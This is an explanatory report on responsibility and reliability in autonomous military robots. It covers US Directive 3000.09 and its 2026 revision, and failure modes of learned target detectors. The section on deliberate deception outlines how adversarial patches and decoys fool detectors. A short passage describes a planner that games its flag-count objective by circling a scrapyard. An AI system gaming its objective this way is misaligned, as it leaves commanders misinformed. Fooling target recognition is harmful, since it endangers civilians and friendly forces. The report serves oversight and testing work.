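# What testers, constraint-setters and operators of military robots need to know

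## What is handed over to a military robot, and who shares the responsibility?

Military robots are uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels that armed forces use to watch, carry supplies, clear mines and, increasingly, attack. People steer many of them continuously from a distance. A *delegated military robot* instead carries out an assigned task for some time without step-by-step human direction. If some of its behaviour comes from training on data, nobody wrote down beforehand exactly what it would do. When such a robot strikes the wrong thing, the person who switched it on may have had little to do with the cause. Other people tested it, decided what it was allowed to attack and ordered the mission, and each relied on the others' work.

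How much armed forces hand over today varies. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine. Most of these drones still depend on a link to a human, and hitting one target with one small drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the link, and most drones are then lost, which gives armed forces a reason to delegate more to the machine. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. It is less clear whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. The paper states that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on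 board a drone, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, apparently referring to its V2U drone.

### A search with limits

In an invented case, an armed uncrewed aircraft searches a fixed area for armoured vehicles for 40 minutes. A detector trained on images picks out likely vehicles in the camera's pictures, and an operator at a control station can abort at any moment. The aircraft has two modes. In report mode, it sends each detection to the operator, who decides which vehicle, if any, to attack. In attack mode, it may strike anything the detector marks as an armoured vehicle without waiting for approval, unless the operator aborts.

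People here hand over only the flying, the searching and, in attack mode, the choice of which vehicle to attack and when. They still decide the mission's purpose, area, duration and kind of target, and they keep the power to stop it. These limits make the arrangement a delegation and not simply a release, and people who never see the aircraft's video plan around them. An infantry company stays just outside the boundary because the aircraft should not attack across it. A supply convoy waits for the search to end and then drives through. If the aircraft strays or keeps flying ten minutes past the end of the search, the company and the convoy are in danger through no mistake of their own.

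Attack mode also changes what the operator knows. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person using an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The operator of the search aircraft knows only that any strike will be on an armoured vehicle, inside the area, within 40 minutes. The operator can know even this only if somebody has established that the aircraft keeps to those limits.

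This is easy for some of the limits. Engineers wrote the boundary rule as explicit instructions, such as "if the next position lies outside these coordinates, turn back", so another engineer can read it and can usually explain afterwards why the aircraft turned where it did.

The detector is a *learned component*, which means its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. People collected a large number of pictures and marked the armoured vehicles in them. A training procedure then adjusted the numbers inside the detector, perhaps millions of them, until its output agreed well enough with the marks. The detector gives each candidate object in a new picture a score, and the object counts as an armoured vehicle if the score passes a threshold that a person chose. No line in the detector describes a tank, so people find out how it behaves mostly by trying it on many pictures,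 and how often it errs depends on the conditions. The limit "armoured vehicles only" therefore differs in kind from the limit "inside this area only", although one order may contain both.

Some machines keep learning while in use, while others stop learning before they leave the workshop. The search aircraft's engineers freeze its detector before the flight, so it does not change from one mission to the next. It can still behave unexpectedly when it meets something unlike its training pictures.

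### The responsibility gap

According to *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018), a person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they had control, meaning that they decided freely and knowingly. Deciding knowingly is the more demanding condition because it covers what people ought to have known as well as what they did know, so a commander cannot avoid responsibility by staying ignorant.

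The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines undermine this kind of control and create a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. Royakkers and Olsthoorn explain that a learning machine can change its factory parameters as it interacts with its surroundings, and often nobody can predict what it will do next. One of Matthias's examples was a medical system that learned to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, but this unpredictability is more worrying in a machine that carries a weapon.

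Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this idea to weapons in his article "Killer Robots" (2007). He argued that the designers cannot be blamed, because the robot's autonomy breaks the connection between their work and what the robot does. Blaming the commander would be unfair, because the commander did not control the robot's decisions. The robot cannot be held responsible either, because there is no way to punish it, a point the roboticist Noel Sharkey has also made. But the ethics of war rests on the assumption that we can identify someone responsible for a wrongful killing. Sparrow concluded that robots should not make life-and-death decisions at all.

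The size of the responsibility gap depends heavily on how strictly one interprets "control". Sparrow allows a large exception. If the designers know that the robot cannot always tell civilians from soldiers, and say so plainly to those who buy or deploy it, he grants that responsibility for such a mistake moves to the commander or state that sent the robot out anyway. If he is right, the gap depends at least partly on what people have found out about the machine and whom they have told.

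The exception does not cover every case. Armin Krishnan, whom Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote, proposed a simple division in 2009. The manufacturer is to blame if the robot leaves its specified parameters, and the commander is to blame if someone uses it in circumstances that make its use illegal. Suppose the search aircraft attacks a tractor and kills a farmer. The aircraft stayed within its area and its 40-minute limit, the detector's score passed the threshold as specified, and the mission was lawful, so neither part of Krishnan's rule applies.

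Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens are not troubled by such cases. In their 2015 proposal, a sufficiently senior officer agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robot does, and if no officer will sign, nobody deploys it. This identifies someone to answer for the robot, but it is doubtful that the officer is responsible in the sense Sparrow had in mind, since the officer knows no more about what the robot does with tractors after signing than before. The proposal might work better as an incentive, because an officer who must answer for the robot has good reason to ask what it does with tractors before signing.

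### Who makes the robot autonomous

Marcus Schulzke, replying to Sparrow in 2013, compared military robots to soldiers in a chain of command. Soldiers act on their own judgment, but superiors at each level limit that freedom with orders and rules, and each level answers for the limits it sets. Schulzke would divide responsibility for a robot's actions in the same way, among its creators and its military and civilian superiors. He also argued, as quoted by Royakkers and Olsthoorn, that its initial programming still constrains the range of actions open to a robot that learns. But a robot cannot bear the part of the blame that a soldier would bear personally for shooting a farmer. The people around the robot have to take up that share, and Schulzke's scheme depends on how well they can do so.

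Noorman and Johnson (2014), in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, argue that "autonomy" is a metaphor when applied to robots and that the debate has treated it as a black box. They cite Sparrow as an example, because he leaves the workings of the robot's autonomy unexplained and then reasons as though it were human autonomy. On their view, people produce a robot's autonomy by deciding which tasks to delegate, how far its behaviour may vary, how to test it and what limits to build in, and they negotiate responsibility among themselves while they do that work.

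In the tractor case, we can ask whether anyone tried the detector on farm machinery and, if so, whether the result reached the planner who chose farmland at harvest time. We can also ask whether anyone told the operator what a doubtful detection looks like, and whether there was time to abort. These questions help identify the people who may share responsibility, without asking who controlled the robot when it fired, the question that made the responsibility gap seem unbridgeable.

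Negotiation does not guarantee that the parties will divide responsibility fairly, or at all. A manufacturer can write its warnings so broadly that they cover everything, and a staff can leave an operator with an abort button and no time to use it. Even a fair division would leave some harm unaccounted for, because a robot may do something that careful people could not have foreseen. Charles Dunlap, a military lawyer, holds that a commander needs a reasonable understanding of the foreseeable consequences and is not responsible for unforeseeable ones. That seems fair to the commander, but it also means that the less people find out beforehand, the more harm will count as unforeseeable, unless "knowingly" still covers what they ought to have known.

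The gap argument therefore still has some force against machines that keep learning in the field and against any machine that people send out without studying it, but it is much weaker against a robot like the search aircraft, which has a frozen detector and fixed limits. Royakkers and Olsthoorn conclude that there may be many good reasons to renounce certain autonomous robots, but that unclear responsibility is probably not one of them. Their conclusion is a little hasty, since they assume that the people concerned know what they need to know.

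### Testers, constraint-setters and operators

A *tester* is anyone who gathers and judges evidence on how the robot behaves, before or after it enters service. For the search aircraft, testers choose the terrain, weather and decoys for the test flights, and decide how many flights are enough. They then judge in which conditions the results support relying on it. Those conditions form its *operating envelope*. It is not up to testers to decide whether the remaining faults are tolerable in a war.

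That falls to the *constraint-setters*, who may never meet one another but together decide what the robot may do, where, when and against what. A lawyer carries out the weapon review, the legal examination of a new weapon before its use. Policy officials approve or refuse the whole type. Commanders issue rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a force may use weapons. A mission planner draws the search area and fixes the 40 minutes. An engineer sets the detector's threshold and writes the instructions for a lost link. The engineer may not think of the threshold as policy, but lowering it means the aircraft will miss fewer armoured vehicles and attack more tractors.

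The *operator* activates, supervises or stops the robot. On the day of the mission, the operator judges whether conditions still resemble those for which others cleared the aircraft, and decides whether to start and whether to abort. A separate person, the commander who orders the mission, decides whether to use this aircraft for this task. An operator who never had that choice should not be blamed for it.

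One person can hold two roles. A commander who orders the search and draws its boundary is also a constraint-setter. An operator who reports that the detector keeps marking haystacks is doing a tester's work. Some combinations are awkward. For example, an engineer who sets the threshold and then runs the trials is judging his or her own choice. Such overlaps are probably hard to avoid in small units, and it helps if people know which job they are doing at a given moment.

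### How the United States classifies such weapons

Countries have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, met in Geneva in November 2026 and, Anews reported, agreed to keep working on the subject for another two years. The United States has its own policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the policy categorizes weapons by the human's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is.

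An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is designed to let an operator halt an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and rank the candidates.

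The directive's definition of a "specific target group" is easy to overlook, but it helps determine whether an operator has selected a target. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not. An operator who tells the search aircraft to attack armoured vehicles in the area has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, however precise the coordinates. The same aircraft with the same detector can fall under any of the headings below, depending on what people delegate to it.

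| Set-up of the aircraft | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Carries no weapon, only reports what it finds | Outside the directive | None |
| Armed, attacks only vehicles that the operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Armed, attacks what the detector marks, operator can abort | Operator-supervised autonomous | Before formal development and again before fielding |
| Armed, attacks what the detector marks, operator cannot step in | Autonomous | Before formal development and again before fielding |

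In the senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. The Department of Defense exempts some autonomous weapons, chiefly operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks so large or fast that they leave little time to respond. An aircraft that searches for vehicles is not exempt. Because it has an attack mode, it needs the approvals even if a unit plans to use only its report mode. A later version needs them again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the reviewers approved. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but Congress must now be told of any waiver.

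Two critiques challenge these categories. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (*Just Security*, 2026) criticizes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and proposes updating the definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS goes further, arguing that the lethal choice increasingly lies in the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many machines at once, while people still read the definition as if it were about the drone. For example, the unarmed search aircraft in the top row of the table is outside the directive even if its reports feed a program that picks targets for artillery, and the person who approves the strike may never look at the original picture. CSIS would count any such program as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without a human.

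Practice may also be moving from one row to the next. A June 2026 Bloomberg story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, described a revision of American targeting doctrine that senior officers had approved in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current systems and AI initiates actions only in the future systems the doctrine describes.

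### What the directive asks of people

The best-known sentence of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human judgment here means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. As the Congressional Research Service points out, this does not require a person to fire every shot manually, though many readers think it does. "Appropriate" has no fixed level and can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. For the search aircraft in attack mode, the judgment could lie almost entirely in the choice of area, time and target type, so the constraint-setters' work is part of the decision to use force.

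The Department of Defense is more concrete about testing. Testers must examine the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended, or else break off or request more input from the operator. After the weapon is fielded, the armed service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. This bears on Matthias's worry, because a robot that kept learning in the field would keep reaching states that testers had not examined, and so would repeatedly need new tests.

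These requirements include no numbers. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence", and its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission. Someone must set the acceptable level for each weapon, and testers cannot determine it from their data.

The duties on training and procedures fall mainly on the armed services. They must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures for use. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the autonomy works and where its limits lie, including when an enemy interferes. The controls must show trained operators the state of the system and which actions fall to them, and must give clear steps for switching functions on and off. Senior commanders may use a weapon only in ways that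 fit its design, testing, approval and operator training. An under secretary maintains certification and curricula for testers. The directive requires lawyers and policy officials to review the weapon, but sets out no particular preparation for them beyond general provisions on military training. This omission is curious, because much of the "appropriate" judgment may rest on the limits they approve.

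There is little public evidence on whether the department follows its own policies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for finding targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials on four said their system's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The survey suggests that monitoring after deployment is harder to arrange than to require, but it does not show breaches of Directive 3000.09, because the principles come from a 2021 memo rather than the directive and some projects were at an early stage.

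### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and attributes undue bureaucracy to earlier administrations. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. It does not contain the phrase "human judgment over the use of force", which is central to the 2023 text. Trump signed it during a dispute over human control of weapons. According to AP, the AI company Anthropic had wanted its contract to rule out use in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary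 Pete Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth, arguing that an update which weakened safeguards or disrupted rigorous reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026). He added that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident, which gives an adversary a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse these risks. His six questions, due for answer by 26 June, included whether the department had assessed the threat of such manipulation, whether it briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to limiting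 civilian harm. There was no draft to criticise, so Gallego objected to the pace and to what a revision might contain. His point about manipulation applies whatever the new text says, because it concerns how well testers have probed a weapon before it goes abroad.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of 6 December 2026 the Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive, and the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. The Pentagon could have changed the directive without publishing the change. By law the secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the Congressional Research Service describes no duty to notify the public.

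Meanwhile, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that, according to Small Wars Journal, would write the 2023 directive into law, so that a secretary could no longer relax it alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House committee's version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. That would partly cover software that proposes targets without firing at them. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the new rules' path through the full Congress uncertain.

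## What should all three know about how learned systems behave?

Even if a revised directive changes who has to approve the search aircraft, the aircraft's detector will behave as it did before. Testers, constraint-setters and operators all rely on assumptions about that behaviour, and they can get those assumptions right without knowing how to program. Most of what they need to know follows from the fact that a learned component tends to do well on cases that resemble its training examples, but nobody can assume it will do well on other cases.

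### What learned components now do well

The clearest success is terminal guidance, which covers the last stretch of an attack. An operator marks a target in the drone's video, and software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. If jamming or a hill cuts the link to the operator, the drone keeps flying towards the target. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted a CSIS estimate that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, and all of its first ten test launches hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde.

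AI targeting used to struggle with moving targets. Bohdan, a member of a Ukrainian unit that had tried it, told Euromaidan Press that the technology was still raw and coped badly with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry reported a trial against moving vehicles, which Censor.NET described in *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit twice in at most three attempts, and six of the seven passed. This is good evidence that the technique can work against a moving vehicle, but weak evidence of how often it works, since a drone that hit only half the time would have had an even chance of passing.

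The technique is also widely used. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The defence ministry said hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

Drones can also find their way without satellite navigation or a radio link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian regiment, said that some systems fly a route unaided by matching their camera pictures to stored satellite maps, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* (2026). An enemy cannot jam this method, but an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might threaten friendly forces or civilians.

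Learned systems recognise objects very well under familiar conditions. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle, and it named 99.1 per cent of the test pictures correctly. It is rarer for one machine to find, select and attack targets independently from start to finish. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Ukrainian systems typically did not do this. At least one report describes a drone that did. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) wrote that Ukrainian investigators had found a small Nvidia computer and object-recognition software in the wreckage. If that account is right, a drone has already done in war what the search aircraft does in attack mode.

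### Why "99 per cent accurate" misleads

Suppose the search aircraft's detector flags 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and 1 per cent of other vehicles, and that the area contains 10 armoured vehicles and 1,000 others, mostly cars, lorries and tractors. On average the detector flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 armoured vehicles and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 others, so only 9.5 / (9.5 + 10), or about 49 per cent, of its flags are correct. In attack mode, about half the strikes would hit other vehicles.

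The manufacturer could still truthfully call this detector 99 per cent accurate. Accuracy is the share of all vehicles that the detector classifies correctly, which here is (9.5 + 990) / 1,010, or 98.96 per cent. A detector that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at 1,000 / 1,010, or 99.01 per cent. Both figures are high because almost all the vehicles in the area are unarmoured, and a detector classifies these correctly by not flagging them.

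A trial with known vehicles shows how often the detector flags a tank. The operator has the reverse problem: there is a flag on the screen, and the operator wants to know how likely it is to be a tank. That also depends on the *base rate*, meaning how common armoured vehicles are among all the vehicles in the area. With A armoured vehicles, N others, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of correct flags is dA / (dA + fN). The same detector gives very different results in different places:

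| Armoured vehicles | Other vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |

A planner can move from the top row towards the middle one by choosing an area with less civilian traffic. The bottom row could describe the end of a successful day, when only one armoured vehicle is left and more than nine flags in ten are wrong, even though the detector has not changed.

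### Away from the training data

The 95 per cent and 1 per cent in the calculation are averages from a test. The calculation holds them fixed, but they can change with the surroundings. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the conditions in which it is used. The search aircraft would face a distribution shift if its engineers had collected their pictures over dry farmland in summer and a commander then sent it over snow.

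In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector finds vehicles in infrared drone pictures from settings it was not trained on. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses vehicles, marks things that are not vehicles or puts its boxes in the wrong place. The detector scored 63.3 on new pictures from the collections used in training, 50.8 on a similar collection and 25.6 on a third set, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. When the team added real infrared pictures from the new settings to the training data, the scores on the last two sets rose to 67.5 and 52.3. Training on local data can therefore restore much of the lost accuracy, if somebody can collect the data before the mission.

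A change of background can sharply reduce a learned system's accuracy. Shaya trained a network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar pictures taken over sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8 per cent of the time on pictures of those scenes held back from training, but 22.8 per cent of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. The radar's downward angle also affects accuracy. In a separate experiment, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45.

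Some detectors get much worse than others when used in a new place. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors on pictures of replica landmines lying on the ground in Italy and tested them on pictures from the United States. All 35 did worse on the American pictures. The one that did best in Italy fell from 90.8 to 47.0, while another fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. These figures use a more lenient version of the score that Eker and colleagues used. A buyer who looked only at the Italian results would have chosen the wrong detector. Even the one with the smaller drop found only about two-thirds of the mines in the American pictures, far too few to make a field safe to walk across.

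Software can check incoming pictures for signs of a shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares existing tools for drones and satellites on whether they detect a shift and how long they take. The delay matters for the search aircraft, which has only 40 minutes.

### Confidence scores that are high and wrong

A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right so that, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) puts it, detections with a score of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. Detectors often become poorly calibrated under a distribution shift, so the score may not show an operator that such trouble has occurred.

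The way networks compute the score helps explain why. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a common method called softmax. The network produces a raw number z for each category it was trained to recognise, and the score for category k is e^z(k) divided by the sum of e^z over all categories. If the raw numbers are 5 for "armoured vehicle", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "car", the score for "armoured vehicle" is 148.4 / (148.4 + 2.7 + 1), or about 0.98. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the arithmetic doesn't ensure that a score of 0.98 is right 98 times in 100. The scores for a combine harvester, which belongs to none of the three categories, must also add up to 1, so one of the categories may score very highly.

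Training tends to push a network's confidence scores too high. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a network can keep lowering the quantity that training minimises by raising its scores on examples it already gets right, without becoming more accurate. Engineers can correct the scores afterwards by comparing them with labelled examples. The correction suits the setting those examples came from, and a unit arriving somewhere new usually has no labelled examples from there to redo it with.

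In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues tested whether a network's confidence scores drop when it sees something unfamiliar. They left one type of ship out of the training data and measured how often an unfamiliar ship got a lower score than a familiar one. A perfect result would be 100 per cent, and chance would give 50 per cent. With tankers left out of one dataset, the best of six models reached only 42.5 per cent, so the unfamiliar tankers tended to get higher scores than the familiar ships. Measuring how far a picture lay from the training examples worked much better there, at 87.9 per cent, but did no better than chance on tankers in the other dataset. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that programs for labelling satellite pictures also tended to be overconfident where cloud covered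 the ground.

Raising the detector's threshold therefore removes the doubtful flags and leaves the confident mistakes.

### Errors that come together

A second pass reduces the ten false flags only if it doesn't repeat the same errors. Suppose the aircraft flies over everything twice and counts only vehicles that it flags both times. If the errors were independent, like separate throws of a die, the false flags would drop to 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1, and about 99 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. But if the ten false flags are ten tractors of one model, with a front loader that looks like a gun barrel from above, the second pass flags the same ten tractors, and about half the flags are still wrong.

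Real errors are often systematic, as in the tractor example. Awais and colleagues took a network trained on pictures from one satellite and tested it on pictures from another. Its overall accuracy was 64.5 per cent, but it recognised 99.76 per cent of the cargo ships and no tankers or fishing boats. Repeating the question does not help much, as *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) found with models that take both pictures and text. The researchers had each model follow coloured paths through a picture and ran every test three times. When two runs of a model both failed on the same picture, they gave the same wrong answer in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model, although a huge number of wrong answers were possible.

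Clustered errors matter most when a machine acts on a sequence of pictures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracking software drops a stopped vehicle ahead after the detector misses it in nine consecutive pictures. Five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the vehicle in 5 per cent of pictures, and each miss were independent, the chance of it missing any given nine in a row would be about two in a trillion. If low sun hides the vehicle, the detector can easily miss it nine times in a row.

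Averages also don't show how errors are spread across missions. An average of ten false alarms per mission can mean none on nine missions and a hundred on the tenth, when the search area includes a sale of farm machinery.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy can cause such errors on purpose. The cheap way is to use a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, which draws attacks because it has the features the detector responds to. A subtler way is to attach a printed pattern to a real vehicle to lower the detector's score. An attacker who has a copy of the detector, or a similar one, can design the pattern by repeatedly calculating and making the small change that lowers the score most. The finished pattern may look like coloured noise to a person standing next to the vehicle.

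*ARMOR* (2026) tests a way of training aerial detectors to resist patches that hide cars. It measures performance on both ordinary and patched pictures, which is sensible because a detector can become harder to fool but worse at its normal work. An attacker can also design a new patch against the improved detector, so success against known patches gives limited assurance.

A copy of the detector may not be hard to get. In the Russian drone that Katola describes, the recognition software was unencrypted and investigators could read it. If the search aircraft crashes in enemy territory, its detection rate from last month's trials may no longer hold, because the enemy can study the detector. The enemy can also try to cause false alarms, for instance by making a neutral country's vehicle look armoured from above. Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon about this kind of manipulation.

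### What a software update can change

Engineers usually improve a detector by retraining it with more pictures. The detector uses the same internal numbers to recognise many different things, so an adjustment that helps it recognise one kind of vehicle can make it worse at recognising other things.

Eker and colleagues used image generators to turn ordinary colour pictures into artificial infrared ones, which they added to a detector's training data. Most of the generators helped. One sometimes moved the vehicles within the picture, so the labels no longer matched, and adding its pictures lowered the detector's score by 4.5 points in each of the two new settings. On the original test pictures, no generator's pictures lowered the score by more than 0.4 points, so a team that only repeated its old test would have approved the harmful update.

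Correct training data can also reduce a network's accuracy. One of Shaya's networks, trained on 40 vehicle types at one radar angle, recognised 22.4 per cent of pictures taken at an angle 45 degrees away. When the training data included the new angle for 30 of the types, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network labelled almost nine in ten of their pictures as one of the 30. Shaya suspects that the network had learned to associate the look of the new angle with the types it had seen there. He calls the results confident misidentifications, but the experiment did not record confidence scores.

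The search aircraft could fail in a similar way. If engineers add winter pictures of tanks but none of tractors, the updated detector may mark any vehicle in snow as armoured. Its results on tanks in snow would still look much better.

### Meeting the objective in an unwanted way

Training adjusts a network to give the right answers, regardless of how it reaches them. Shaya blanked out the vehicles in pictures of the ten military types, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around each one, then trained and tested a network on the altered pictures. It still named the right type 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so something in the background evidently differed from type to type.

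This shows only that a network *can* do the task without the vehicle. Stronger evidence comes from the civilian vehicles in new scenes, where removing the background from the training and test pictures raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, because the background had been misleading the network. A larger model, first trained on about 180,000 radar pictures, did even better than the ordinary network when the vehicle was missing, so more radar data did not fix the problem.

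Simpler machines can also do what people specified rather than what they wanted. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood discusses missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. Such a missile works reliably but "predictably misbehaves" near a civilian transmitter, and Wood blames whoever used it there. Blaming the user is fair when the missile's rule fits into one sentence. It is harder to justify with a learned detector, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and people may discover that it depends on the background only after they move it to new terrain.

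The same problem can arise in the aircraft's route planner. If engineers train it to produce as many flags per hour as possible, it may learn to circle over a scrapyard. That would meet its objective, but the commander would learn nothing about the rest of the area.

### Several robots at once

Testing each robot alone does not show how a group will behave. For example, engineers might program two search aircraft to share detections. To avoid missing a column of tanks, they might have each aircraft lower its detection threshold near any vehicle the other has reported. They might also allow a strike on a doubtful detection if both aircraft have flagged it. If the first aircraft then reports a tractor with a middling score, the second lowers its threshold and flags the tractor too. The first counts this as independent confirmation and attacks. On its own, neither aircraft would have attacked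 the tractor, and both worked as programmed.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains why such loops are hard to stop. A tightly coupled system has no slack between its parts, so one part affects the next before anyone can intervene. Operators may also be unaware that the parts interact. Opposing forces might end up in a "flash war", in which each side's machines respond to the other's faster than people can follow.

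UNIDIR argues by analogy with disasters such as the Chernobyl meltdown and the loss of two space shuttles. These suggest that careful organisations can fail to foresee how parts interact, but a commander cannot use them to estimate how likely two search aircraft are to mislead each other. Public measurements of armed robots interacting seem to be scarce, so this property has the least evidence.

### Language-model agents

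A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language. An *agent* built around one can also make a plan, use other software, look at the results and decide on the next step. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic quotes an American strategy of January 2026 that promises agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A few days later the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for software that directs uncrewed vehicles from plain-language orders. It is unclear to what extent such agents have been used in combat. For instance, there is no public evidence that one is central to Lattice, Anduril's command software.

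An image detector performs a narrow task, and testers can count its errors. Davidovic's example gives an agent a much more open task. A commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent might find a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing in images from three cameras, and reply with a probable answer and its reasoning. Older software could do this only if somebody had programmed the goal in advance.

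Davidovic picks out four features that make agents useful, and each adds something people must know. Because an agent takes the initiative, a constraint-setter has to know which sensors and vehicles it can direct without approval. Because it interprets reports, an operator needs to know which ones it set aside. It might treat a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 as one vehicle, and if they came from two, one will be missing from the map. An agent also breaks a goal into smaller ones and can reorder them during the mission, so a tester has to examine its intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Finally, an agent keeps a memory, so what it has stored by next week may change how it acts even if nobody has updated the model, whereas the search aircraft's frozen detector will still give the same output for the same picture.

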